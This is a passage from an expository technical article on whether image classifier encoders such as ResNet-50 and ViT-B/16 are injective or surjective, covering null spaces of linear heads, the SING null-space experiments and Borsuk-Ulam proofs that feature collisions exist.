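# What image classifiers' features encode, and whether the encoder is injective or surjective

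## The encoder, the linear head and the questions asked of them

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and assigns it to one class from a fixed list, for example one of a thousand kinds of animal and object. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks: long chains of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, the weights, a computer tunes on labelled pictures. Most of these networks split into two parts. The encoder, written f, turns an image x into a feature vector f(x), a list of d numbers. The linear head turns that list into one score per class, called a logit:

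logits = W f(x) + b

W is a grid of weights with one row for each class and one column for each feature, and b holds one constant per class. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) writes the classifier in this form and notes that training adjusts W, b and f together. After training, engineers often discard the head and keep the encoder, with its weights frozen, to compute features for other tasks.

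The head is a single matrix multiplication, so linear algebra describes it completely. The encoder f has dozens of layers and no formula short enough to be informative. People who want to know what a network has extracted from an image mostly work with the feature vector f(x), so they need some basic facts about f. They ask whether f is injective, meaning that no two different images have the same feature vector. They also ask which feature vectors images can produce (the range of f) and whether these include every vector in the feature space (surjectivity). The question of what the numbers in the vector mean is harder to state precisely, and its answer depends partly on the other two.

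### Two standard encoders

Most encoders in the literature are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. Both are built from a few recurring operations. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) introduced in *Layer Normalization*, takes the numbers a layer holds for one input, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each. A residual connection adds a block's input x to its output F(x), so the block only has to learn the change F(x).

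Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Cross-entropy training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This loss depends on the image only through the logits, and no term in it directly favors mapping two images of the same class to different features.

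The usual example of a convolutional network is ResNet-50, one of a family that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) presented in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained it on 1.28 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, in 1,000 classes. A convolutional layer slides small filters over a grid of numbers and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The responses of one filter form a channel. A 224 × 224 colour image, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, goes through ResNet-50 as follows.

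| Step | Shape (height × width × channels) | Numbers held |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 |
| Max pooling (keeps the largest value in each small window) | 56 × 56 × 64 | 200,704 |
| 3 residual blocks | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 |
| 4 residual blocks | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 |
| 6 residual blocks | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 |
| 3 residual blocks | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 |
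| Average pooling: the feature vector | 1 × 1 × 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Linear head: the logits | – | 1,000 |

The first convolution turns the image's 150,528 numbers into more than five times as many, and the count stays above 150,528 until the last group of blocks. The steepest drop comes at the end, where average pooling replaces the 49 values in each channel with their mean, leaving one feature for every 73 or 74 pixel values. Each residual block ends in a ReLU, so the values being averaged are never negative, and neither are the features.

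*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. The ViT-B/16 version cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. A 224 × 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values. A learned linear map turns each square into a patch token, a vector of 768 numbers, and the network adds a learned code for the square's position. The two figures of 768 match by coincidence, since the designers took the token width from BERT, a language model. The 196 tokens therefore contain 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, as many as the image has pixel values.

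The tokens then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an attention step gives every token a weighted mixture of the other tokens, and then a small two-layer network processes each token separately, using GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Each step has LayerNorm before it and a residual connection around it. The number of patch tokens and their width stay the same through all twelve layers, so the representation shrinks only when the network summarises the tokens.

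To summarize the image, Dosovitskiy and colleagues put one extra vector, the CLS token, in front of the 196 patch tokens. It starts as the same learned constant for every image, so it can get information about a particular image only through attention. A final LayerNorm turns it into the output vector of 768 numbers, 196 times fewer than the patch tokens hold. Another option is to average the patch tokens, as ResNet-50 averages its 49 positions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first got very poor results from averaging, but they traced these to the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and found that the two methods work about equally well. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) also found little difference. *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k* (Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov, 2022) reported somewhat better accuracy from averaging with a smaller model,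 76.5% against 75.0% after 90 passes through the training data.

The choice between a CLS token and averaging therefore matters little for accuracy, but it matters more for where the information sits, so "the features of a vision transformer" can mean quite different things. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, trained a separate linear classifier on each individual token. In a model with a CLS token, these classifiers did very poorly on average, which they took as confirmation that the CLS token collects the class information. In a model trained with averaging, the results looked more like those for ResNet-50, where classifiers trained on single positions do poorly in early layers and much better near the end.

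The boundary between the encoder and the head is also somewhat ambiguous. The original vision transformer used a small two-layer network as its head during pretraining and a single linear layer during fine-tuning. Beyer and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two. If the feature vector is defined as the input to the last linear layer, the hidden layer of a two-layer head is part of the encoder.

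### The definitions on a small example

A function with two inputs and one output is enough to show all the definitions at work. Let x and y be two pixel values, for the moment any real numbers, and let

g(x, y) = max(0, x + y)

This is a sum followed by a ReLU, a network with two pixels and one feature.

A function is injective if no two different inputs give the same output. The function g is not injective, because (1, 2) and (3, 0) both give 3. Such a pair is called a collision. The preimage set of an output is the set of all inputs that give it. For the output 3, this is the line x + y = 3. For the output 0, it is the half-plane where x + y is zero or less, because the ReLU maps every negative sum to 0. For the output −1, it is empty.

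The range is the set of outputs that occur, here all numbers from 0 upwards. A function is surjective onto a target set if every member of that set is the output for some input. So g is surjective onto the numbers from 0 upwards but not onto the whole number line. Every function is surjective onto its own range by definition, so asking whether a function is surjective is informative only when the target set is chosen on other grounds. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, choose the target with safety in mind. They ask whether, for any specified output, including a harmful one, some input makes a trained network produce it.

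The answers depend on the function's domain, the set of allowed inputs. Suppose x and y must lie between 0 and 1. Then the sum is never negative, so the ReLU has no effect, and the range shrinks to the numbers from 0 to 2. The outputs 0 and 2 now have one preimage each, (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the outputs in between still have many.

If x and y must be whole numbers from 0 to 255, as in an ordinary image file, there are 65,536 possible pairs but only 511 possible sums, so x + y still has collisions. The function 256x + y has none, because its output is a two-digit number in base 256 whose digits are x and y. It is therefore injective on this grid of whole numbers. It is not injective on the square that contains the grid, where x and y can again take fractional values, because (1, 0) and (0.5, 128) both give 256.

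### Which images, which layer, which target

Three domains matter for image encoders. The pixel cube is the set of all images whose pixel values are real numbers between 0 and 1. For a 224 × 224 colour image, it has 150,528 dimensions. The 8-bit images are those whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 places them on a grid inside the pixel cube. At this size there are 256 to the power 150,528 of them, a finite number with more than 362,000 digits. Natural images are the small part of all possible images that looks like photographs of the world. Nobody has an exact boundary for this set, so experimenters use a collection such as ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs instead.

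Natural images stored in the usual format are a subset of the 8-bit images, which are a subset of the pixel cube. Any collision between two photographs is therefore also a collision in the cube, so an encoder that is injective on the cube is injective on photographs. The converse does not hold, because an encoder may have infinitely many collisions in the cube without any two photographs colliding.

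Results that seem to contradict each other often differ only in the domain. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer language model, different prompts lead to different final vectors for all settings of the weights except a set of zero volume. The prompts are sequences of limited length from a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many of them. The theorem does not cover the pixel cube, which is a continuum. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) calls the same kind of model non-invertible in the strict sense, because its building blocks are not one-to-one on arbitrary inputs. Badger adds that on a finite collection of inputs, it is enough to check that there are as many distinct outputs as distinct inputs, and in practice there nearly always are. Distinct outputs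 are not enough for the more demanding standard he then proposes, which is that someone can find the inverse with a feasible amount of computing, set at about 96 hours on a V100 graphics processor.

The domain should also consist of images already at their final size. Training programs usually crop images to 224 × 224 pixels, so two files that differ only outside the crop become the same input. The cropping causes this, not the encoder. Shifting or rescaling the pixel values beforehand does not matter, because it can be undone.

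A claim about injectivity also needs to specify the layer. A network computes its final vector from the patch tokens, so two images with identical patch tokens must have identical final vectors. Two images with different patch tokens may still have the same final vector, for instance if the network averages the tokens and the averages are equal. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, says that the map from pixels to the last hidden layer is not one-to-one and that any of the pooling layers will confirm it. The conclusion may well be right, but the argument as stated is missing a step. Pooling gives the same result for many different grids of numbers, but the argument also has to show that the earlier layers produce two such grids from two different images.

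Whether an encoder is surjective also depends on the target set. ResNet-50 is not surjective onto the set of all lists of 2,048 real numbers, because its features are never negative. A better question is whether it can produce every list of 2,048 non-negative numbers. Yousefzadeh defines the domain of feature space as the encoder's range, but he imposes the non-negativity condition when he searches that space for points on the boundary between two classes. The encoder's range may be much smaller than the set of all non-negative lists.

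### Why the answers matter for interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal numbers encode. If the encoder maps two images to the same features, anything computed from those features is the same for both images, including the logits, the output of any other classifier trained on the features, and any description derived from them. No analysis of the features alone can therefore recover how the images differ.

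Exact equality is hard to observe on a computer that rounds its numbers, so experimenters also look for approximate collisions, which are pairs of inputs whose feature vectors agree within a stated tolerance. Nikolaou and colleagues, for example, use a threshold distance of 10⁻⁶. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025), a study of medical images, reports a looser kind of match, in which very different images can have very similar representations. This is weaker than a true collision because a later layer could amplify the small difference that remains.

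The range matters because much interpretability work consists of editing features and watching how the output changes. An edited vector outside the range corresponds to no image, so the network's response to it may not reveal much about how the network handles images. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an edit can move a vector outside the region that features normally occupy. Suppose the feature vectors of one class fill a disc of radius r. A vector that combines the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point is r√2 from the centre, outside the disc, even though each coordinate occurs within the class. They extend the argument to every shape except boxes aligned with the axes.

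Grant and colleagues also measured this kind of shift for three common editing methods and found it in all of them, but they do not conclude that the methods are invalid. Edits along the null space, the directions that have no effect on the next layer's result, do not undermine claims about that result, while other edits can activate pathways that natural inputs leave dormant. They compare edited vectors with the set of vectors that natural inputs produce, which is narrower than the range over the pixel cube. A vector unlike that of any photograph might still belong to an image that looks like noise, so whether an edited vector "describes no image" again depends on which images one allows.

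## What the linear head reads from the features and what it ignores

Because the head is linear, we can calculate exactly which changes to the features alter the logits of any trained classifier. Two images with different feature vectors can still get identical logits, so a classifier can have collisions even if its encoder has none.

### Splitting a feature vector into two parts

Suppose there are c classes and d features, so W has c rows and d columns. Every such matrix has a singular value decomposition:

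W = U S Vᵀ

U and V are square matrices whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and Vᵀ is V with rows and columns swapped. S has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in descending order and never below zero. The number of singular values above zero is the rank of W, written r. The columns v₁, v₂, … of V form a new set of d axes for the feature space, and along these axes the head has a simple form:

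Wz = σ₁(v₁·z)u₁ + … + σᵣ(vᵣ·z)uᵣ

Here v₁·z is how far z extends along the first axis, and u₁ is the first column of U. The sum does not include the last d − r axes, which span the null space. The first r axes span the row space, as do the rows of W.

Let V_row hold the first r columns of V and V_null the rest. The projector P_row = V_row V_rowᵀ extracts the part of a vector that lies in the row space, and P_null = V_null V_nullᵀ extracts the part in the null space. The two parts add up to the original vector. For any v in the null space, Wv = 0, so

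W(z + v) = Wz + Wv = Wz

Conversely, if Wz = Wz′, then W(z − z′) = 0, so two feature vectors with the same logits differ by a vector in the null space of W.

A head with two classes, A and B, and three features is small enough to work through by hand. Let the logits be

A = z₁ + z₃ and B = z₂ − z₃

The rows of W are then (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), and the decomposition gives three axes:

| Axis | Singular value | Effect of a step along it |
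|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 2)/√6 | √3 | A rises and B falls by the same amount |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 1 | A and B rise by the same amount |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | none (null space) | No change |

The feature vector (1, 2, 2) gives the logits 3 and 0. It is the sum of a null-space part, (−1, 1, 1), and a row-space part, (2, 1, 1), and the row-space part alone gives the same logits. Adding any multiple of (−1, 1, 1) to the feature vector does not change the logits. Some of the resulting vectors, such as (−1, 4, 4), have a negative entry, so no image produces them if the encoder ends in a ReLU.

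### Counting the ignored directions

The rank of a matrix is at most the smaller of its number of rows and its number of columns. The head of ResNet-50 has 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns, so its rank is at most 1,000, and it completely ignores at least 1,048 independent directions, more than half of the feature space's dimensions. If a vision transformer with 768 features and 1,000 classes has a full-rank head, the rank is 768, so the head ignores no direction and the logits fully determine the feature vector. This difference follows from the two feature widths and isn't evidence about what either network learned.

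The class probabilities depend on even less of the feature vector than the logits do. Adding the same number t to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by eᵗ, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and 1,000 logits have 999 independent differences. In ResNet-50, at least 1,049 independent feature directions have no effect on the probabilities. In the small example, the probabilities depend on one direction out of three.

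*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) reports that in ResNet-50, the feature direction that shifts all logits equally almost perfectly matches the axis with the smallest nonzero singular value. It reports the same for many other networks. The paper suggests that W's response to this direction weakens during training because the loss does not depend on it. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits supports this explanation. For each image, it sums to zero across the classes, so an ordinary gradient step leaves the sum of the rows of W unchanged. Weight decay, which is commonly added to pull all weights towards zero, then shrinks that sum and, with it, the head's response to the direction.

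More surprisingly, they found that the direction that shifts all logits equally overlaps with several of the top principal components of ResNet-50's features (the directions along which the features vary most), and most of all with the first. Much of the variation between images therefore lies along a direction that doesn't affect the class probabilities, so the variance of the features is a poor guide to what the head uses.

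A head without an exact null space can still respond very weakly to some directions. By the formula for Wz, a step of length ℓ at right angles to the null space changes the logits by at least σᵣℓ, where σᵣ is the smallest nonzero singular value. A step along the axis for σᵣ changes them by exactly that much. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound to identify feature changes that barely affect the logits. When σᵣ is tiny, the 768-feature head is mathematically injective, but small rounding errors in the logits can hide large differences in the features.

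### The rows of the head as class prototypes

Each row wᵢ of W belongs to one class and has as many entries as the feature vector z. The logit for class i is wᵢ·z + bᵢ, which is large when z is long and points in a similar direction to wᵢ. Méndez and colleagues tested how much of a classifier's accuracy comes from direction alone. They took five networks whose heads covered the 21,841 classes of ImageNet-21K, kept the rows for the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, and assigned each image to the row at the smallest angle to its feature vector. This method ignores the constants b and the lengths of the rows.

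| Encoder | Ordinary head | Angle only |
|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 82.71% | 82.10% |
| CAFormer | 80.81% | 80.28% |
| ConvFormer | 80.76% | 80.08% |
| ConvNeXt | 83.29% | 82.67% |
| TinyViT | 82.31% | 81.30% |

Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point. Méndez and colleagues conclude that each row acts as a prototype of its class. They then tested whether the prototypes are arranged as language would suggest. For each class, they listed the nearest other classes by comparing rows, listed them again by comparing a text encoder's vectors for the class names, and measured how much the two lists agreed. The lists from the rows agreed with the text lists better than lists from average feature vectors did, even when each average covered 50 images of the class.

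The rows also worked better than class averages for matching captions to photographs. They fitted a small network to connect BEiT's features with text, using either 1,000 rows or 1,000 class averages, each paired with a class name. On photographs from the Flickr30K collection, the network's top-ranked caption was correct 32.3% of the time with rows and 21.1% with averages.

"Close to text" means that the rows and the class names have similar neighbours. The two encoders were built separately and need a fitted map between them, so the phrase does not imply that the rows and names occupy the same place in a shared space. The rows are also separate from the image features, and a simple classifier learned to tell the two apart with 99.75% accuracy. A null-space part in the image features cannot easily explain this gap, because a full-rank head with 21,841 rows and far fewer columns has no null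 space.

Adding the same vector u to every row of W shifts every logit by u·z, so the softmax probabilities stay the same for every image, but the angles between the rows and the features change. A classifier's predictions therefore determine its prototypes only up to a common shift, and the good results of Méndez and colleagues also depend on the particular rows that training produced.

### What the null space contains: the SING experiments

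Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, tried to describe in words what classifiers carry in their null spaces. Their method (SING stands for Semantic Interpretation of the Null-space Geometry) starts from the feature vector z of a real image and removes its null-space part:

z′ = z − P_null z

The head gives z and z′ the same logits. To find out how they differ in meaning, the method passes both to CLIP, a pair of encoders for images and text whose training gives an image and its caption similar vectors. A classifier's features do not fit into CLIP's space directly, so Yadid and colleagues fit a translator T for each classifier. It is a linear map, and they choose it to make T(z) close to the vector e that CLIP itself gives the same image, by minimising

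‖T(z) − e‖² + λ‖T‖²

The second term keeps the translator's weights small. Two scores, both in degrees, then compare the vectors before and after the removal:

- The Image Score is the angle between T(z) and T(z′). It measures how much the translated vector changes overall.
- The Attribute Score is the angle between T(z) and the CLIP vector of a phrase, minus the angle between T(z′) and the same phrase. It is positive if the removal brings the vector closer to the phrase.

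The usual phrase is "an image of a" followed by the true class. Angles obey the triangle inequality, so the Attribute Score can never exceed the Image Score in magnitude. Yadid and colleagues want a classifier to have a high Image Score, because it should tolerate changes in background, colour or pose. They also want an Attribute Score near zero, because what the classifier ignores should be irrelevant to the class. In an example series in the supplement to *Make it SING*, changes are barely visible below about 3° of Attribute Score and 10° of Image Score. The method's demonstration page, *SING* (2026), counts an Image Score above 12° or an Attribute Score above 4° in magnitude as substantial leakage.

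They applied the method to five ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 feature vectors per model drawn from all 1,000 classes. Four are convolutional networks: ResNet50, ResNeXt101, EfficientNetB4 and BiTResNetv2. The fifth, DinoViT, is a vision transformer with self-supervised pretraining on unlabeled images. DinoViT had the highest ratio of Image Score to Attribute Score, and ResNeXt101 had the lowest. For individual classes, DinoViT's Attribute Scores were typically below 1° in magnitude. ResNet50's varied more between classes, and porcupines and sports cars were among the classes that leaked the most.

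Besides removing the null-space part, Yadid and colleagues steered features towards a chosen phrase without changing the logits. They computed the direction in feature space that most quickly brings T(z) closer to the phrase, projected it onto the null space, and took a step along the projection. To compare models, they steered the features of sports car images towards "an image of a jellyfish" and set the step length so that the Image Score was 40° for every model.

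| Classifier | Size of Attribute Score towards "jellyfish" |
|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 12.38° ± 0.52° |
| ResNet50 | 12.04° ± 0.25° |
| ResNeXt101 | 11.15° ± 0.53° |
| BiTResNetv2 | 9.19° ± 0.31° |
| DinoViT | 5.0° ± 0.59° |

Yadid and colleagues interpret the low figure for DinoViT as resistance to this kind of manipulation. They also show pictures of sports cars and other objects turning into jellyfish or camels, but these were generated by an image generator from the translated CLIP vectors. The edited feature vectors have the same logits as the originals by construction, but the pictures might not, and the paper bases no numerical claim on them.

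### Does DinoViT really leak less?

The supplement's code uses DinoViT's CLS token, with a width of 1,024, as the feature vector. With 1,000 classes, a full-rank head on these features has 24 null directions, while ResNet50's head has at least 1,048. If a feature vector pointed in a random direction, about 51% of its squared length would lie in ResNet50's null space and about 2% in DinoViT's. Real feature vectors are not random, but these figures show how much of the difference could come from the shapes of the heads alone. Removing 24 of 1,024 directions will usually change a vector very little, whatever the network has learned.

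This affects the class-by-class scores most, because they depend directly on how much the removal takes away. It affects the ratio of the two scores less, because halving a small displacement roughly halves both. The steering experiment gives every model the same Image Score, but it searches for a jellyfish direction among 24 dimensions in one network and more than 1,000 in another, and a larger space is more likely to contain a good one. A simple control would be to repeat the ResNet50 experiments with 24 random directions from its null space.

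The supplement gives no feature widths for the other three classifiers. It also lists EfficientNet-B0 where the main text has B4. Yadid and colleagues repeated their ranking with a different vision-language model in place of CLIP, and the order did not change. They also extended the ranking to a wider set of networks. Neither check equalizes the number of null directions across networks.

DinoViT is also the only transformer among the five and the only one with self-supervised pretraining. Yadid and colleagues attribute its result to pretraining on a large and varied set of images beyond ImageNet. But ResNeXt101 also had a separate pretraining stage, with weak labels, and it came last. ResNeXt101 is still more accurate than ResNet50 (82.6% against 76.1%), so a worse ratio does not imply a less accurate classifier.

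Using only the CLS token also affects what SING measures, because information left in DinoViT's patch tokens never reaches the feature vector and so cannot be counted as ignored. A network can get a low leakage score because its encoder discards information or because its head uses all the information it receives.

The translator also adds uncertainty. On 2,000 test images from 16 classes, the average cosine between the translated features and CLIP's own vectors was 0.8946, which corresponds to an angle of about 26.5°. This angle is more than twice the largest score in the steering table. The two are not fully comparable, because the scores compare two outputs of the same translator, and an error common to both may largely cancel. More flexible translators did only slightly better, with a best average cosine of 0.9049, so the linear form is probably not the main cause of the misfit.

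SING's comparison depends on how accurately the translator T maps the null-space part of the features, since T is linear and T(z) − T(z′) = T(P_null z). In one of the paper's checks, classifiers were trained on row-space features before and after translation, and their accuracies had a correlation of 0.972 across models. This is good evidence about the row space, but SING changes only the null-space part.

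A translator that keeps its weights small can also produce what looks like leakage. Suppose two features always carry the same signal and the head uses only the first, so the second is a null direction. The penalty on large weights is smallest when the translator takes half of the signal from each feature, so removing the second feature leaves the translator with half the signal. The Attribute Score may then change even though the head had access to the whole signal. A large score therefore shows that the null space contains information related to the class, but the row space may contain that information too.

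Finally, the translator learned from the features of real images, and a 40° step produces vectors that may be unlike any of them. Grant and colleagues found shifts of this kind with other editing methods. The word "jellyfish" may therefore reflect how the translator extrapolates as much as anything in the classifier.

### Ignored information as a fault and as a resource

Even if the scores were exact, class information in the null space would not obviously be a defect. Yadid and colleagues call it highly undesirable and point to a security risk, because someone could change the meaning of the features at one layer without changing the decision. An attacker would need access to the network's internal values, or an image that produces the edited features. The decision would still be safe, since moving the features within the null space changes no logit. The danger is greater for other programs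 that use the same features, such as an image search or an interpretability tool, which may report a jellyfish that had no influence on the classifier's output.

The directions that a linear head ignores may be useful to people who reuse the encoder, because a new head trained on the same fixed features can read them. Gupta, Ajanthan and colleagues (2022) give an example from self-supervised training in *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning*. In that setting, the training loss depends on the features only through an extra layer, the projection head, which engineers discard after training. Using a linear projection head, they split each feature vector into a part in the head's row space and a part in its null space, and trained a linear classifier on each. On CIFAR-10, STL-10 and TinyImageNet, the null-space part gave higher accuracy than the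 projection head's output. On ImageNet, it gave lower accuracy than the output but did far better than chance. The full feature vector gave the highest accuracy on all four datasets.

Zöngür and colleagues found that the ignored directions are useful for detecting images unlike any in the training set. Their detector compares a new image's feature vector with those of training images, and they varied which part of the vector it used. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. This is the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%.

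| Part of the feature vector | Very different images | Similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that matter most to the head | 76.34% | 70.18% |
| Whole vector | 87.77% | 71.75% |
| Ignored and nearly ignored directions | 92.74% | 67.51% |
| Exact null space | 92.20% | 66.43% |

The exact null space alone beat the whole vector by more than four points on images very different from the training classes, such as close-ups of textures, but did worse on images close to those classes. Zöngür and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that the loss never acts along the null space, so the network keeps the behaviour of its random starting weights there. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the loss can affect the null-space part without pushing the features along it directly. Training changes the encoder's weights, which also determine that part, and the null space itself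 moves as W changes.

Cook, Zare and Gader proposed in 2020 that a long null-space part marks an image as an outlier. In *Don’t forget the nullspace!* (2023), Idnani, Madan and colleagues argued that the null space can also explain why classifiers fail on images from a new domain, such as drawings after training on photographs, because the features of the new images fall into the null space of the features learned from the original domain. In the small example, this would leave the head with no basis for choosing a class, since a feature vector along (−1, 1, 1) gives the logits 0 and 0 however long it is.

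Idnani and colleagues showed the effect in several networks on five benchmarks: RotatedMNIST, PACS, TerraIncognita, DomainNet and ImageNet-R. Projecting the features at intermediate layers onto the directions that gave the highest training accuracy consistently improved results on the new domains. Their null space depends on what a network learned from its training data and may differ from the exact null space of the final head, so a network with 768 features and 1,000 classes could also fail in this way.

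Some detectors use only the logits, from which they compute a "free energy", the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. These detectors cannot distinguish a familiar image from an unfamiliar one if the two images' features differ by a null vector, so they cannot use the directions that help the detector of Zöngür and colleagues. To address this, Isaac-Medina and colleagues insert a linear layer that reduces the number of features before the head, and add a training penalty that raises the smallest singular value. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 33.66% to 28.22% on CIFAR-10, from 50.96% to 42.77% on CIFAR-100, and from 39.33% to 36.50% on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

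The extra layer shrinks the null space of the last matrix, but it cannot shrink the set of directions in the encoder's original features that have no effect on the logits. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single matrix, whose rank is still at most the number of classes. Any benefit from the narrower layer must come from how it changes what the encoder learns during training.

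## Whether two images can have the same features: what can be proved

Whether two images can share a feature vector, and not just the logits, depends on the encoder, but the existing proofs require very little information about its layers. On the pixel cube, some two images must share a feature vector if the encoder is continuous and reduces the number of dimensions. For 8-bit images in exact arithmetic, the proofs depend instead on the smoothness of the encoder's building blocks. Once a computer rounds its results, counting the possible images and feature vectors settles some cases.

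### Every continuous encoder has collisions in the pixel cube

A function is continuous if a small enough change in its input changes its output by as little as we like. Convolution, ReLU, max pooling, averaging and attention are continuous. LayerNorm is also continuous if it adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. A chain of continuous functions is continuous, so ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are continuous whatever their weights.

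Consider first an encoder with a single feature, and a circle of images around a mid-grey image. Let D be the feature's value at one point on the circle minus its value at the opposite point. Moving the first point halfway round the circle swaps the two points, which reverses the sign of D. Since D changes continuously along the way, it must be zero somewhere, and there two opposite images have the same feature value.

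The Borsuk-Ulam theorem, a standard result in topology, extends this to any number of features. For every continuous function from a sphere in d + 1 dimensions to lists of d numbers, some two opposite points of the sphere have the same output. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so we need a sphere in 2,049 dimensions that fits inside the pixel cube:

1. Divide 149,577 of the image's 150,528 pixel values into 2,049 blocks of 73, and fix the remaining 951 at mid-grey, 0.5.
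2. Take any list u of 2,049 numbers whose squares add up to 1, and set every pixel value in block j to 0.5 + 0.5uⱼ. No uⱼ is below −1 or above 1, so the image lies in the pixel cube.
3. The distance of this image from mid-grey is 0.5√73, about 4.27. The images for all possible lists u therefore form a sphere of that radius.
4. By the theorem, there is a list u for which the images of u and −u have identical features. They are √73 apart, or about 8.5.

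The two images the theorem guarantees may look almost identical. If the difference is spread evenly, each pixel value changes by about 0.022, or between five and six of the 255 steps in an image file, and both images look flat grey. Using the surface of a box instead of a sphere, so that the largest uⱼ in magnitude is exactly 1, rules this out. The theorem still holds, because projecting from the centre turns the box's surface into a sphere and keeps opposite points opposite. In the resulting pair, at least one block is 0 in one image and 1 in the other. If each block consists of neighbouring pixels, this is a patch of about 24 pixels that is black in one image and white in the other.

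The same argument works for the 768 features of ViT-B/16, with 769 blocks of 195 pixel values and a distance of about 14. It also works around any image with no pixel value at exactly 0 or 1, using a sphere small enough to fit in the cube. Colliding pairs therefore exist arbitrarily close to every such image, but the image itself need not belong to one. In the earlier example, which summed two pixel values between 0 and 1, the outputs 0 and 2 each had only one preimage.

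Collisions are nonetheless the normal case, as a local count of dimensions shows. Where the encoder is differentiable, a matrix with 2,048 rows and 150,528 columns describes how the features of ResNet-50 respond to small pixel changes. Its null space has at least 150,528 − 2,048 = 148,480 dimensions, so at least that many independent pixel directions leave the features unchanged to first order. In ResNet-50, small enough steps in these directions leave the features exactly unchanged, because convolutions, ReLU and pooling make the encoder linear (plus a constant) in a small region around almost every image. Almost every image in the cube therefore has infinitely many others nearby with exactly the same features. In a vision transformer with smooth activations, a straight step in such a direction may change the features slightly, but near almost every image there is a curved path along which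 they stay constant.

A better loss or more data can change which images have the same features, but no training can make the encoder injective on the cube.

### Where the dimensions run out

The theorem applies whenever a layer has fewer numbers than the image has pixel values. The difference is the fewest dimensions that can be lost at that layer.

| Layer | Numbers held | Smallest possible loss of dimensions |
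|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first convolution | 802,816 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, after the group of 6 residual blocks (stage 3) | 200,704 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, after the last group of blocks (stage 4) | 100,352 | 50,176 |
| ResNet-50, after average pooling | 2,048 | 148,480 |
| ViT-B/16, patch tokens | 150,528 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16, CLS token or average of the tokens | 768 | 149,760 |

In ResNet-50, the dimension count first guarantees collisions in the last group of residual blocks, before the average pooling. Yousefzadeh's conclusion that the encoder is not one-to-one is therefore correct on the cube. He relies on pooling to reach it, but the proof does not need to.

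A zero in the last column does not mean that the layer is injective. The first step of ViT-B/16 multiplies each square of pixels by a 768 × 768 matrix, which is injective unless the matrix is singular. Every later step has the form x + F(x). When x is a single number, such a step is injective if F changes more slowly than x. If F falls faster than x rises, two different inputs can give the same output. Some architectures enforce the first condition in order to be invertible, but a standard vision transformer does not.

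The final LayerNorm also affects whether the encoder can be injective. It subtracts each token's mean, so a token's 768 numbers can then vary in only 767 independent ways. The 196 patch tokens therefore span 196 × 767 = 150,332 dimensions, 196 fewer than the image, and by Borsuk-Ulam, two images in the cube must have identical patch tokens after this step. Keeping the CLS token as well raises the total to 197 × 767 = 151,099, which is more than the image's dimensions, so the dimension count no longer rules out injectivity.

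### Why a finite set of images is different

On 8-bit images, even one feature can be enough. Let the encoder be a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights drawn at random from a bell curve. Two different images x and x′ have the same sum only if

w₁(x₁ − x′₁) + w₂(x₂ − x′₂) + … = 0

For any two different images, the weights that give both the same weighted sum form a flat sheet with zero volume in the space of all weights. There are finitely many pairs of 8-bit images of a given size, so all these sheets together still have zero volume. A single random weighted sum therefore almost surely gives every such image a different value, just as 256x + y gives a different value for every pair of whole numbers x and y from 0 to 255.

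This is consistent with the result for the cube, because the cube contains uncountably many pairs of images. Each pair still collides for only a zero-volume set of weights, but by the Borsuk-Ulam theorem, these sets together cover every possible choice of weights.

Nikolaou and colleagues extend the argument from a weighted sum to a whole transformer language model, and from random weights to trained ones. Their proof has five steps.

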